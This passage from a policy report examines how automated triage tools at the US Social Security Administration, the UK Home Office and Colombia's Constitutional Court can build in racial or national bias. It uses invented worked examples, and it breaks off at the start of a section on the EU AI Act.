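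The large number of cancer claims could explain some of the racial gap, but it could also hide a bias. Each column of the invented figures below represents 10,000 applicants, and the model flags 2% of the claims that don't mention cancer.

| | Group A | Group B, fewer cancer claims | Group B, thinner cancer records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that mention cancer | 1,000 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Share of those that the model flags | 50% | 50% | 30% |
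| Other claims that the model flags | 180 | 188 | 180 |
| All flagged claims | 680 | 488 | 480 |

In the second column, the model treats cancer claims from both groups alike, and B has fewer flagged claims because fewer of its members report cancer. In the third, members of B report cancer just as often as the other group, but their claims score lower because their records are less detailed. The overall gap is almost the same in both columns. An auditor could distinguish the two cases by comparing the groups on cancer claims alone, where there is no gap in the second column and a gap of 20 percentage points in the third.

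Even that comparison can fail. Perhaps 1,000 people in group B really have cancer, but 400 of them apply before a doctor has diagnosed it and write "weight loss" and "exhaustion" on the form. The data would then look exactly like the second column, and the auditor would conclude that the two groups have different illnesses, although they differ only in how soon they can see a doctor. The more closely auditors control for what applicants write on the form, the more of this disadvantage they will treat as a legitimate explanation.

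### If past approvals were themselves skewed

Comparing selection rates can reveal a gap caused by biased approvals, but it can't identify the cause. Checking the model's predictions against those approvals wouldn't help, because the predictions would match them.

A cut-off can also turn a modest bias in past approvals into a large difference in who gets a quick decision. For example, two kinds of claim might both deserve approval 90% of the time, but examiners might have approved 90% of the first kind and only 80% of the second, which comes mostly from one disadvantaged group. A model that learned these rates perfectly and flagged every claim with at least an 85% chance of approval would fast-track all claims of the first kind and none of the second. Real scores depend on many details of each claim, so the effect would be less extreme, but it could still be large.

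This bias would also be easy to miss. If SSA checked whether examiners approve flagged claims from each group at the same rate, it might find that they do, because the model had flagged only claims that examiners tend to approve. If examiners kept refusing too many of the disadvantaged group's other claims in the ordinary process, those decisions would become new data that seemed to justify the low scores.

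The Social Security Administration could use appeals as a partial check on the model. It could look at claims that the model left off the fast track, the state agency refused and a judge later approved, and see whether they came disproportionately from some groups. This would miss people who never appealed, and GAO's findings are a reason not to assume that the judges' decisions were correct.

Deaths would be a better check in one respect, because they don't depend on anyone's opinion of a claim. SSA's research database already links applications to death records. Koudou and Dely counted deaths only among people who won benefits, but an auditor could also count deaths among people the agency refused. If the model had flagged 40% of the white applicants who died within a year and 25% of the Black applicants who did, that would be a strong reason to look for missed claims, regardless of how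 examiners had decided them.

This test has limits too. It misses severe disabilities that don't shorten life, and some people die of causes that nobody could have predicted from their applications. Poor access to treatment can also make a survivable illness fatal, so the two groups of applicants might not have been equally ill when they applied. SSA would again need to get or estimate each applicant's race.

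To find missed claims of other kinds, the agency could send a random sample of unflagged applications to its fast-track examiners. A court can often judge a case's importance from its papers, but a thin disability file may not show how ill the person is, so the examiners would need to gather the missing evidence as well as read the file.

### Changes since the study

Abt gave SSA several options for addressing the differences, but the agency doesn't say in its summary whether it adopted any of them. Others have proposed changes that would each help different people.

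Lowering the cut-off would fast-track claims that now fall just short of it. It would do little for someone whose form is nearly empty, and the average fast-track claim would take longer. Letting examiners add claims by hand could help people whose illness is obvious to an experienced reader but whose claims the model doesn't flag, but it would also let any bias among examiners affect who gets priority.

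The task force suggests using the time that automation saves to work on underdeveloped claims. It would also like AI tools to identify those claims and suggest what information would complete them. This seems the most promising idea for people with thin records, because it addresses the missing evidence instead of relying on a model's guess. It would require a second model, with a label for whether a claim needs help rather than whether staff will probably approve it. It would also depend on SSA keeping enough staff to do the extra work.

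The fast track was still in use in September 2026. SSA says on its page *Quick Disability Determinations (QDD)* that it continues to refine the model to reflect recent applicants and better identify "strong candidates for expedited processing". The page does not mention the bias study or any regular comparison between groups. An agency could get better at identifying strong candidates every year without learning whether its model was missing fewer deserving claims.

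Under guidance from the Biden administration, SSA required a report on bias and its mitigation for any AI system that affects people's rights. The Trump administration repealed that guidance, and in April 2025 the task force could not tell which of SSA's safeguards would survive. The agency now calls AI "super intelligence", and its page *Super intelligence at Social Security* offers a public list of its systems and a plan for complying with the newer federal rules. The page provides some transparency, but it is not evidence that anyone is monitoring the fast track for racial differences.

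SSA also uses machine learning to set priorities among appeals. Its 2024 inventory lists the PATH model, which selects cases that are likely to succeed at a hearing for early review by judges or senior staff. *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) describes another model that SSA staff built for pending hearing cases. Staff generally handled the cases with the highest predicted chance of approval first, but the predictions were hidden from adjudicators to avoid influencing their decisions.

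That model predicted approval in 10% of cases, but the average rate of fully favourable decisions was 2.5% to 3%. Even if it identified every successful case, at least seven in ten of its positive predictions were wrong. SSA officials still found it useful for moving likely approvals up the queue. This is plausible because a model can rank cases better than chance even when it greatly overestimates the probability of approval.

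GAO's evidence concerns decisions at hearings, so it applies more directly to models like these than to the fast track. Such a model, if trained on cases in which unrepresented Black claimants were less likely to win, could also make similar claimants wait longer for their hearings. Abt's study covered only the fast track for new applications.

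## Sorting immigration cases at the UK Home Office

While a high score on the American fast track gets a disability claimant a quicker decision, a high rank at the Home Office, the British ministry responsible for immigration, more often leads to closer checks, a delayed wedding or steps towards removal from the country. Lawyers and campaigners have uncovered three of the ministry's sorting tools, mostly through freedom of information requests and threats of legal action. As far as outsiders know, only the one used for marriages was trained on data.

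| Tool | What it sorts | How it sorts | What a high rank can lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa streaming tool (2015–2020) | Visa applications | Apparently by rules, including a list of nationalities that depended on past results | Closer scrutiny |
| Marriage triage tool (from 2019) | Couples who plan to marry | With a classifier trained on past referrals | An investigation into whether the marriage is a sham |
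| Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases, or IPIC (piloted in 2016) | People liable to detention or removal | By rules that staff wrote | Enforcement action |

### Visa ratings and a list of suspect nationalities

The streaming tool gave each visa application a red, amber or green rating. The Home Office handled about 2.9 million applications in 2015/16, according to *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul*, a 2017 report by the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration. Officers had to examine red applications more closely and justify any approval to a more senior colleague. *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020), on the UK Human Rights Blog, reports that officers approved about 99.5% of green applications but only 48.59% of red ones. A red application was therefore about 100 times as likely to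 be refused as a green one.

The Equality Act 2010 treats nationality as part of race but allows a minister to authorise more rigorous examination of people of certain nationalities. The Home Office had such an authorisation and kept a list of suspect nationalities. Applicants with a listed nationality automatically got a red rating. Other applicants' nationality could also count against them, combined with factors whose weights the Home Office never disclosed.

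One reason for inclusion on the list was a high number of "adverse events", such as overstaying or working without permission. A refused visa also counted. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a campaign group, and Foxglove, a legal non-profit, asked the courts to review the tool. They argued that it was discriminatory, and that it was irrational because it based its risk ratings of people partly on its own earlier ratings.

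The Home Office withdrew the tool in August 2020, before a hearing. The department denied that the tool was discriminatory, and its lawyers wrote that the redesign did not mean it accepted the allegations, the Immigration Advice Service reported. Although no judge ruled on the tool, Foxglove called the case the first successful judicial review of a British government algorithm, according to Statewatch's *Threat of legal challenge forces Home Office to abandon "racist visa algorithm"*.

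### How the loop could work

Two hypothetical nationalities, X and Y, each submit 1,000 applications a year, of which 100 have a fault that justifies refusal. Officers find half the faults in a brief check and 90% in a close one. The ministry lists any nationality with a refusal rate above 8%. One year, a dishonest visa agent submits a batch of forged papers for X's nationals, which pushes X's refusal rate above that threshold. The forgeries then stop, and X's applications are again no worse than Y's.

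| Every later year | X, on the list | Y, not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Applications with a fault | 100 | 100 |
| Faults that officers find | 90 | 50 |
| Refusal rate | 9% | 5% |
| Result | Stays on the list | Stays off the list |

X can never get off the list, even though all 90 refusals are correct. The loop can arise without any prejudiced officers if the ministry checks one group more closely and then counts what it finds. If the red rating also made officers suspicious enough to refuse 5% of X's 900 sound applications, another 45 people would be refused visas and X's refusal rate would rise to 13.5%. In this example the gap persists from year to year without growing.

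The Home Office could have broken the loop by checking a random sample of all applications closely, whatever their rating, and using only that sample to compare nationalities. In the example, X and Y would then both have a refusal rate of 9%.

The documents establish two parts of this loop: refusals counted as adverse events, and officers refused red applications far more often than green ones. It is reasonable to infer that the loop kept particular countries on the list, but testing this would require the dates on which each nationality joined and left the list, and a breakdown of its adverse events by type. The UK Human Rights Blog compares the tool to reinforcement learning, in which software adjusts itself according to its results. However, a list and a running count are enough to produce the loop, and the Home Office disclosed nothing to suggest that the tool trained itself.

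The Home Office promised that during the redesign it would sort applications by "person-centric attributes" and would not use nationality. EIN, an immigration law news service, reports that an "interim workflow routing solution" replaced the tool in 2020. ICIBI's *An inspection of visit visa operations*, which covered December 2022 and January 2023, examined how the Home Office monitored a later system, the Complexity Application Routing Solution. Removing nationality ends the automatic red ratings but leaves any proxies for nationality in place.

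### Couples rated red or green

British registrars must tell the Home Office about a proposed marriage if one of the partners has limited immigration status or none. The ministry then decides whether to investigate it as a sham. In a sham marriage, the couple have no genuine relationship and want to get round immigration controls. An investigation extends the notice period before the wedding from 28 days to 70, according to the Home Office's *Marriage investigations* (2025). If officials decide that the marriage is a sham, a partner can lose permission to stay.

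An algorithm has rated these couples red or green since at least April 2019, as the legal charity Public Law Project revealed in *Sham marriages and algorithmic decision making in the Home Office* (2021). Officials were supposed to investigate couples rated red but did not need to investigate those rated green. The tool was a random forest, the type of classifier that worked best for the Mexican prosecutors in Zacatecas. The Home Office trained it on referrals from a three-year period, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Home Office algorithm to detect sham marriages may contain built-in discrimination*.

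The Home Office introduced the classifier partly to reduce discrimination. It had previously sorted couples by fixed rules, which it thought left more room for explicit discrimination. But the classifier learned from the outcomes of cases that staff had handled under the old system.

The classifier used eight criteria, but outsiders know only three: the age difference between the partners, the number of journeys they had made together, and whether the registrar had noticed unusual behaviour. By early 2023 the Home Office had cut the number of criteria to six, and it is unclear whether the three known ones were among them.

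A graph released by the Home Office shows that the tool gave a red rating to between 20% and 25% of couples with a Bulgarian, Greek, Romanian or Albanian partner, compared with about 15% of couples with a Pakistani partner and 10% of those with an Indian partner. The Bulgarian and Greek figures came from fewer than 500 marriages each, but the Romanian and Albanian figures came from more than 1,250 each, so chance can't explain the gaps for Romanian and Albanian couples.

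Accounts differ on the role of nationality. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism understood from the Home Office's equality assessment that nationality was used but did not decide the outcome alone. Witnesses in a later tribunal case took the assessment to mean that nationality was not a criterion. The Home Office explained the gaps by saying that the criteria were more likely to occur together in couples of these nationalities. By that explanation, the criteria acted as proxies for nationality, whether or not nationality was also an input.

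### Was the marriage tool biased?

Public Law Project argued that some nationalities failed too often relative to their share of migration to the UK. This is a poor comparison because the red rate is already a percentage of the couples referred, so the size of a community shouldn't affect it. The rate should be compared with the share of referred couples whose marriages are shams. Nobody outside the Home Office can estimate that share, and the Home Office may not know it either.

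Better evidence comes from the witness statement of Reuben Binns, an Oxford computer scientist, which appears in the First-tier Tribunal's *Public Law Project v Information Commissioner* decision. Binns described several ways bias could have entered the tool, without claiming to know which had. Registrars might report couples from some cultures as behaving oddly, and the tool would take those reports as an input. Investigators might also have distrusted couples with a ten-year age gap, checked them more thoroughly and so found more shams. The training data would then seem to confirm their suspicions. This is label bias, and it works the same way as the close checks on nationality X.

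Even if nobody was biased, a single model could still be wrong more often about couples from one community. For example, a large age gap might be a good sign of a sham marriage in most communities but normal in that one. Binns pointed out that a separate model for that community might fix this, but the developers would have to use nationality to build it.

According to Legal Action Group, a legal publisher, the Home Office said in reply to a request from Public Law Project that bias in the historical training data was an ongoing concern. However, it told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism that the system was "not indirectly biased". It may have investigated the concern and found no bias, but it has published no test that shows this.

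In early 2023, the First-tier Tribunal accepted that there would be "some indirect discrimination", a phrase campaigners often quote. It did not rule that the tool was unlawful. The appeal, which it dismissed, was about whether to release the tool's criteria. The Home Office was not a party, and the tribunal did not examine whether the ministry could justify the difference as a proportionate way to detect sham marriages.

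Public Law Project then threatened the Home Office with a judicial review. The campaign group Privacy International says in a footnote to its *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office* (2025) that the Home Office withdrew the algorithm after this correspondence and has since replaced it. Chiusi's *Automated Discrimination* (October 2026) lists red and green flags for couples among the tools still in trial or use. Its publisher, the Open Rights Group, campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions. The replacement therefore seems to do the same job, but it is unclear whether it also learns from past cases.

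### The public sector equality duty

One ground of the threatened case was the public sector equality duty in section 149 of the Equality Act, which requires public bodies to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate unlawful discrimination, advance equality of opportunity and foster good relations between groups. The duty governs how a body reaches its decisions rather than the result, so a ministry can comply and still use a tool that flags one nationality more often, but it has to look into the effect properly and with an open mind.

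The leading case on algorithms is *Bridges*, a 2020 Court of Appeal ruling on South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition. The court held that the police had breached the public sector equality duty because they had never tried to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The police pointed out that officers checked every match before acting on it, but the court did not accept this as a substitute for investigating the software. It also held that the manufacturer's wish to keep its data secret did not excuse the failure to investigate.

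The duty is weaker for immigration functions, where the Act removes the requirement to consider advancing equality of opportunity for age, religion, nationality, and ethnic or national origins. Public Law Project relied on both that requirement and the need to eliminate discrimination, but only the second clearly applies to a gap between nationalities.

The Home Office carried out an equality assessment of the marriage tool, which is how the graph became public. It wrote that the different failure rates were a record of the nationalities involved and not in themselves indirect discrimination. Binns replied that they were indirect discrimination unless the Home Office could justify them, and knew of no justification it had offered. On this evidence, the Home Office noticed the gap but did not establish whether the tool was right about the couples it flagged. A court might well have found that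 insufficient after *Bridges*, but the dispute never reached a ruling.

### Rules for choosing whom to act against

The Home Office told the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the regulator for data protection and freedom of information, that IPIC "is not trained", meaning it has no training data. The tool applies "business rules", each of which includes or excludes cases under set conditions. Managers can narrow the results, and staff get a list in order of priority. This account appears in the ICO's *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice* (2024). A tool like this can't absorb bias from old decisions by itself, but the people who write its rules can build bias into them.

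Privacy International obtained redacted manuals and a data protection assessment after a year of requests. They list 17 categories of personal data, including nationality, gender, markers of poor health or vulnerability, criminal records, data from electronic tags and "associations" with other people. There appear to be six sets of rules:

- preparing people for removal
- handling failed applications to the EU Settlement Scheme, which lets EU citizens who lived in the UK before Brexit stay
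- moving people to digital reporting, in place of other ways of keeping in touch with the authorities
- choosing action to take when people report
- tracing people who have absconded
- sharing cases with other public bodies

The manuals show that staff can filter cases by nationality in at least two of these, removals and digital reporting. In *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government*, Privacy International argues that this may be direct discrimination. For removals, the Home Office gave a practical reason in its equality assessment. It wanted to find suitable people for charter flights, and a country will usually admit only its own nationals. It is much harder to see why nationality should affect who moves to digital reporting.

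Privacy International also suspects that the data on associations causes indirect discrimination, because some groups are over-represented in police records. This is plausible, but the rules that use the data are secret, so nobody outside the Home Office can tell how large any effect is.

The Home Office says that IPIC recommends only which case a caseworker should take forward next, not whether to grant or refuse an application or bail. Privacy International accepts that this may be strictly true. But a case that moves forward can end in detention, and in an earlier reply to the Chief Inspector the Home Office listed "detention on reporting" among the actions that IPIC covered. Of two people with identical cases, the one whose name comes up first may be detained while the other goes home.

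### Do staff simply accept what IPIC recommends?

Caseworkers must accept or reject each recommendation, although some rules also let them put it on hold. They must explain a rejection but not an acceptance. Under several sets of rules, they have 20 days to reverse a rejection but only five to reverse an acceptance. Privacy International calls these features "design nudges" and argues in *Automating the hostile environment* that busy officials will rubber-stamp recommendations because it is less work.

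The first nudge is the more convincing. Staff have to fill in a form only when they disagree with a recommendation, so rejecting it takes slightly more work than accepting it. According to the manuals, reasons for rejection help to find faults in the rules or the data. That is a sensible aim, but the Home Office would also learn about faults by asking for reasons in a random sample of acceptances, which could include wrong recommendations that staff missed.

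The time limits could have opposing effects. A mistaken acceptance soon becomes hard to undo, which is bad for the person concerned. But a caseworker who knows that a rejection can be reversed for 20 days might be more willing to reject.

The Home Office says it sets no targets for acceptances or rejections and encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations. Accepting a recommendation does not start any action until someone also enters it in the main casework system. The guidance on how to review a case varies. Staff who trace absconders must check both IPIC and the main case records. Privacy International found no explicit instruction in the guide for failed EU Settlement Scheme cases to review anything before accepting a recommendation.

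The documents show how the screens and deadlines work, but not how often staff reject recommendations. The Home Office could easily calculate this rate, since IPIC records whether staff accepted each recommendation and managers can already download reports of all activity in the system. A rejection rate of 1% would justify a closer look, though it would not prove that staff were careless, because the rules might be very accurate.

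Privacy International filed its complaint with the ICO on 18 August 2025. The complaint covers IPIC and a second tool, which is used to review whether people on immigration bail should keep wearing GPS tags. Privacy International asks the regulator to order the Home Office to stop using personal data in both tools. Among other things, it argues that human review is so limited that some decisions are in effect fully automated, which data protection law restricted at the time. Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* reported that the regulator was looking into the claims. Privacy International's case page, *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, records no outcome, and Chiusi still counted IPIC among the Home Office's tools in October 2026.

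The Information Commissioner's Office accepted in its 2024 decision that Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) was not an automated decision-making tool and involved no profiling. But that decision was about freedom of information, and Privacy International says the Home Office's own data protection assessment describes IPIC as profiling.

### Can human review cure a biased ranking?

The Home Office's main reply to all these criticisms is that its tools allocate work while people make the decisions. This reply deserves weight because a red rating was not a visa refusal, and the tribunal noted that the investigation, rather than the triage, determines what happens to a couple. Since at least the end of 2021, staff have also had to review every red rating by hand before an investigation begins.

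But much of the harm would remain even if investigators were always right. In the invented example below, sham marriages are equally common in both groups, but the tool rates group B cases red twice as often. Staff pass every red case to investigators, who never make a mistake.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Couples referred | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Sham marriages among them | 100 | 100 |
| Couples rated red | 100 | 200 |
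| Shams that investigators find | 40 | 80 |
| Genuine couples investigated | 60 | 120 |
| Shams among couples rated green | 60 | 20 |

Although no genuine couple ends up with a finding against them, twice as many genuine couples in group B have to delay their weddings and answer questions about their relationship. Meanwhile, most of group A's sham marriages go ahead. The records show twice as many shams in group B, which would bias the next model trained on them. An auditor who checked only the red cases would miss the problem, because 40% of them are shams in each group. Investigating 100 randomly chosen green couples from each group would reveal it, by finding about seven shams in group A and two or three in group B.

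Human review can correct a wrong rating only if someone examines the application. Too little scrutiny of green-rated applications seems to have been a weakness of the visa tool. According to EIN, David Bolt, then the Chief Inspector, was satisfied in 2020 that officers did not automatically refuse red applications, but found it less clear that they assessed green ones individually.

Reviewers may also defer to the rating. Foxglove argued that a red rating led officers to give more weight to evidence against the applicant, and cited the gap between approval rates of 99.5% and 48.59%. That gap is weak evidence, since a tool that sorted applications accurately would also produce one. The Chief Inspector's 2017 report, which Foxglove also cited, is better evidence because it found that the streaming tool had become a "de facto decision-making tool".

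Officers also had an incentive to refuse red visa applications, because they had to justify approvals to a superior. Similarly, a caseworker who rejects an IPIC recommendation has to give a reason. In both systems, the extra work usually falls on the official who wants to decide in the migrant's favour.

The Home Office could measure how much officers defer to the rating by hiding it from a random group of them and comparing their decisions with those of colleagues who saw it. American disability officials took a similar precaution when they hid a model's predictions from the people deciding appeals. The Home Office could also add fictitious files with deliberately wrong recommendations to the queue and count how many of the errors staff catch.

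Even an independent-minded reviewer depends on accurate records. In November 2026 the ICO reprimanded the Home Office for launching Helios, a separate system for border checks, without a proper way to correct wrong data. According to the ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (2026), staff sent 87 correction requests in the first ten days to a team that could no longer make the corrections, and inaccurate data led officers to detain people wrongly for extra checks. The reprimand doesn't concern IPIC, but if IPIC recommends action because of an error in someone's file, a caseworker who checks the same file will see the same error.

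### Secrecy and what outsiders can test

The Home Office argues that people would use details of its tools to evade them, for example by making their cases look low priority. Both the ICO and the First-tier Tribunal accepted this. The argument is fair for some criteria, since a couple in a sham marriage could take a few trips together, but weak for age and nationality, because nobody can change the first or easily change the second. Joseph Tomlinson, a law professor at York, told the tribunal that officials should assess the risk of disclosing each criterion instead of withholding them all.

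Outsiders can test a tool for bias without knowing the weights it gives its inputs. Binns explained that an analyst can look for direct discrimination using a list of the inputs, and for indirect discrimination using the results for each group. The Home Office could publish, for each nationality, how many couples it rated red, how many of those marriages it found to be shams, and the results of a random check of couples rated green. These figures seem unlikely to help anyone arrange a sham marriage.

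Delays in disclosure hinder outside scrutiny almost as much as refusals do. Public Law Project requested information about the marriage tool from 2020 to 2022, then learned that the Home Office had already changed the criteria and the rules on manual review. Any bias that outsiders demonstrated might therefore have been in a version that staff no longer used.

The British government has a standard for publishing details of its algorithms, which in principle should make it easier to get information about the Home Office's tools. Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) describes the standard's extension to all departments. But the Open Rights Group says in *AI being embedded across immigration system in ‘near total secrecy’* (2026) that officials still routinely cite national security when they refuse requests about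 immigration tools. The Home Office could let an independent auditor examine the tools in confidence and publish only the results by group, which would meet most of its concerns about evasion.

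## Labelling cases by set criteria at Colombia's Constitutional Court

Home Office staff wrote the rules that IPIC uses to pick people for enforcement action, and the ministry keeps those rules secret. Colombia's Constitutional Court also chose written rules over a trained model, but it did so to help staff find cases in which someone's rights may need protection.

Anyone in Colombia can ask a judge to protect their fundamental rights by filing a claim called a tutela. The judge has ten days to rule and must put the claim ahead of everything except habeas corpus. People file tutelas to get medical treatment, for example, or to make a government office reply to them. *La IA contra la congestión judicial* (2026), a column in the Colombian magazine *Semana*, reports over 1.2 million tutelas in a year, about 437,000 of them filed because officials had not answered a request on time.

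Every tutela ruling goes to the Constitutional Court, which reviews very few of them, to settle how judges should interpret fundamental rights. In 2022 it received 633,463 rulings and selected 407, about one in 1,560 (Sierra Cadena, 2024, *Implementación de la Inteligencia Artificial en las Altas Cortes de Colombia*). By August 2026, 5,600 tutela rulings were arriving every day. The court's president said it would need until 2028 to catch up (Semana, 2026, *La escandalosa cifra de tutelas que llegan a diario a la Corte*).

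A claimant whose case the court does not select has already had a ruling and the chance to appeal. But selection gives the claimant another chance at a different result, and the court sometimes extends its decision to other people in the same situation. If the court overlooked one group's cases, the whole group could be disadvantaged.

### How the court chooses

Two justices, drawn by lot each month, select the cases. The law lets them choose "with no express grounds and at their sole discretion", and nobody can appeal their decision. They consider only some of the rulings. Law students working at the court summarise cases for preselection, and members of the public can ask the justices to consider a case. If the justices leave a case out, a colleague or an authority such as the Ombudsman has 15 days to insist that they look again.

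The court adopted a list of criteria in 2015, after allegations that one of its justices had taken bribes to influence which cases it selected. Some criteria concern the law, such as whether a case raises a new question or the judge ignored the court's precedents. Others concern the person, such as the urgency of protecting a right or the need to take account of someone's membership of a specially protected group.

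A model trained on past selections would learn patterns beyond these criteria. In 2022 health cases made up 24.7% of the tutelas received but 17.7% of those selected, while due process cases made up 16.7% of those received and 33.7% of those selected. A due process case was therefore nearly three times as likely to be selected as a health case, and the model would learn to rank health cases low. That might be right if most of them raise settled questions, but a developer couldn't tell from the selections alone.

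### From Prometea to PretorIA

The court began with a predictive system called Prometea, which the public prosecutor's office in Buenos Aires already used. Prometea compares a new file with earlier ones, finds how those were resolved and proposes the same solution. It can also draft the opinion for a prosecutor to sign. The court tried it on tutela rulings between November 2018 and January 2019. Its developers reported that it processed 2,016 rulings and suggested 32 priority cases in under two minutes, a job they said would take a person 96 working days. Nobody seems to have published a check of whether those 32 cases deserved priority.

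*PretorIA and automating the processing of human rights cases* (Saavedra and Upegui, 2021) gives the fullest account of what happened next. Saavedra and Upegui, of the Colombian research centre Dejusticia, wrote it for the digital rights organisation Derechos Digitales. The court told them that it had learned from the pilot about poor data, ownership of the code and variables that could bias machine learning. After considering other suppliers, it chose the Buenos Aires team again, this time for PretorIA, a different tool that was built to the court's own specifications and made no predictions.

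Saavedra and Upegui say that the court designed the tool around its own needs. They don't conclude that it gave up prediction because of bias. Other possible reasons are that universities and campaigners had questioned the project and that the law gives the choice of cases to the justices. In early 2020, the court's president was still talking about teaching the machine to think.

PretorIA checks the text of a judge's ruling for categories that court staff have defined. For each category, the team writes a rule specifying which expressions must appear and in what combination. A rule for children refused medical treatment, for instance, might require a word for a minor together with a refusal by an insurer, and exclude rulings in which the insurer had since provided the treatment. Staff can see which categories a ruling contains, search for similar rulings and produce statistics. The software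 does not score cases or suggest which to select.

### What written rules avoid

The Swiss models relied on a record of which decisions a court had considered important. PretorIA uses written criteria instead, so it can't reproduce a court's past habits unless someone writes them into the rules. Even if the justices had passed over claims from one region for years, a rule about refused treatment could still find those claims. Staff can also read, debate and change the rules.

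Colombia's prosecutors, by contrast, used PRiSMA, a machine-learning tool that predicted reoffending from police and prosecution data. They later suspended it because of the high risk of bias, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Colombia* (2026).

PretorIA's rules can take protected characteristics into account, because a claimant's age, sex or ethnic group can be a reason for the court to take the case. Saavedra and Upegui say that this information is used only to select cases and never counts against anyone's rights. That is true of each case on its own, but the court selects only about 400 a year, so selecting one claimant's case leaves one fewer place for the others. It therefore matters which groups and problems have a category.

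### Where bias can still enter

The people who choose the categories draw on the court's experience, so a problem that the court has long neglected may not get a category. The court started with health, which left about three-quarters of tutelas for later. Staff may also drop a category if the software detects it badly. This is sensible, but the hardest categories to detect are probably those that judges describe in many different ways, and discrimination may well be one of them.

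Detection can also be uneven. PretorIA reads the judge's ruling instead of the original claim, so a claimant's poor writing does less harm. But if the judge never mentions that the claimant is Indigenous or disabled, no rule can find it. Judges in different regions may also use different expressions, and scanning a paper ruling can introduce errors. (Since July 2020 the court has accepted paper only in exceptional cases, so scanning should matter less now.)

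To measure accuracy, staff labelled about 2,500 rulings by hand and compared their answers with the software's. The assessment gives no hit rate, and a single overall figure could hide a large gap between groups of rulings. For example, if a category applied to 9,000 rulings from cities and 1,000 from rural courts, and the software found 95% of the city rulings but only 60% of the rural ones, its overall hit rate would still be 91.5%.

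A sample of 2,500 might not reveal the problem. If 250 of those rulings came from rural courts and the category applied to 4% of them, the staff would have only ten examples. Software that finds 60% of such rulings in the long run would find at least eight of the ten about one time in six, and so appear to work well.

Cases that fit no category are a particular problem because novelty is one of the court's own criteria. A rule can detect only what somebody anticipated, so a ruling on a new question may get no label, or only routine ones. It can still reach the justices if a law student notices it or the claimant asks, but claimants with lawyers are more likely to know they can ask. The court could check for missed cases by having staff read a random sample of unlabelled rulings.

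The labels' effect depends largely on how carefully people read the rulings without labels. The court told Saavedra and Upegui that it did not plan to reduce the number of law students. As of March 2026, PretorIA was processing about 4,500 cases a day and people still reviewed each one individually, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice. That review must be very quick. At ten minutes each, 5,600 rulings a day would keep about 117 people busy for eight hours. If staff look mainly at rulings with promising labels, the labels will act as a ranking even though the software doesn't produce one.

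### What is known about PretorIA in 2026

Saavedra and Upegui found that PretorIA posed no tangible risk to individual rights. They reasoned that it sorts texts rather than people, that it organises information a person would otherwise have to look for, and that nobody has a right to have their case selected. They still wanted someone to monitor it in use.

Their conclusion is reasonable for individual claimants but less so for groups. A court that regularly overlooked rulings about Indigenous claimants would treat them unequally, even if none of them had a right to be selected. The assessment also predates the system's use and relies on documents and interviews. Nobody seems to have published test results for PretorIA broken down by sex, ethnicity, disability or region.

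The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice reports that Prometea identifies relevant cases with 96% accuracy and has cut the court's selection of urgent cases from 96 days to two minutes. The time saving matches the 2018–19 pilot, and Saavedra and Upegui had already complained that the developers were wrongly attributing the pilot's results to PretorIA. The accuracy figure means little unless we know what counted as relevant, especially because the court selects so few cases.

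It is also unclear whether PretorIA still works purely by rules. In 2020, the court's technical team described a system without machine learning, but Sierra Cadena, who led the project for the Universidad del Rosario, lists machine learning among PretorIA's technologies. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice calls it a "trained search engine". The Universidad del Rosario's *La IA solo debe apoyar las decisiones judiciales no sustituirlas* (2026) calls for strict transparency and supervision to prevent discrimination, because people can't see the whole process.

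In 2020 the court promised to publish the code in due course, which would answer most of these questions. Refusing would be awkward, because the court has ruled in another case that the authorities violated someone's right to public information by withholding the source code of a health app.

### Proposals in India and the UK

*A Comprehensive Framework for Efficient Court Case Management and Prioritization* (2025) proposes a system for ranking cases in Indian courts, which have about 52 million pending. Unlike PretorIA, the system scores each case, using its age, its severity, the sections of law involved and an urgency level entered by an advocate or court registrar. Cases with higher scores should be heard earlier, and the system raises the score of any case that has waited beyond a set limit.

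Advocates and judges helped set the weights for sections of the criminal codes. But a regression model then adjusts the weights using the outcomes of past cases, so bias in those outcomes could still affect the ranking.

In the published example, an assault case with a score of 0.50 gets a hearing on 15 September, two weeks after a contract case with a score of 0.45, despite its higher score. This is probably because new cases and cases that have already had a hearing have separate daily quotas. If so, an auditor who checked only the scores would misjudge who waits longer.

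In simulations with 10,000 invented cases, the model had an F1 score of 99.7%. That score is not evidence of fairness, because invented cases can't show how the system would treat real people, and the framework includes no test for any protected characteristic. The framework relies on the expert weights and planned audits to keep criminal cases from crowding out civil and family ones. The urgency level needs auditing too, since a litigant whose advocate marks everything "Urgent" could move ahead of one with a more scrupulous advocate.

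The Administrative Justice Council, a British oversight body, makes a more general proposal for tribunals in England and Wales in *Digital Reform and the Tribunal User Experience in the Modernised Tribunal Service* (2026). The council supports using either rule-based systems or supervised machine learning to sort new appeals. The software could check whether an appeal is eligible, flag missing evidence or suggest a type of hearing. The council thinks the immigration and social security tribunals are well suited to early use of AI, and says transparency and auditability are essential.

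It treats the two technologies as alternatives for the same job, although only a trained model can learn bias from earlier appeals. The Administrative Justice Council did not test either approach for bias. Its evidence came from interviews, focus groups and written responses, and it did not interview any appellants. It heard from advisers and representatives instead, so it missed the experience of people who appeal without one. The council says these people often send in unstructured or irrelevant material. Software that expects standard documents is most likely to go wrong on their appeals.

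## The EU AI Act and court rules on ranking cases

A court in the European Union that wants to use software to sort or rank its cases must first establish whether the law treats this as judging or as office work, because that determines which duties apply under the EU's AI Act of 2024. The Act reserves most of its requirements for "high-risk" systems. Courts may use such systems, but the developers and the courts must then take steps against bias, among other things.

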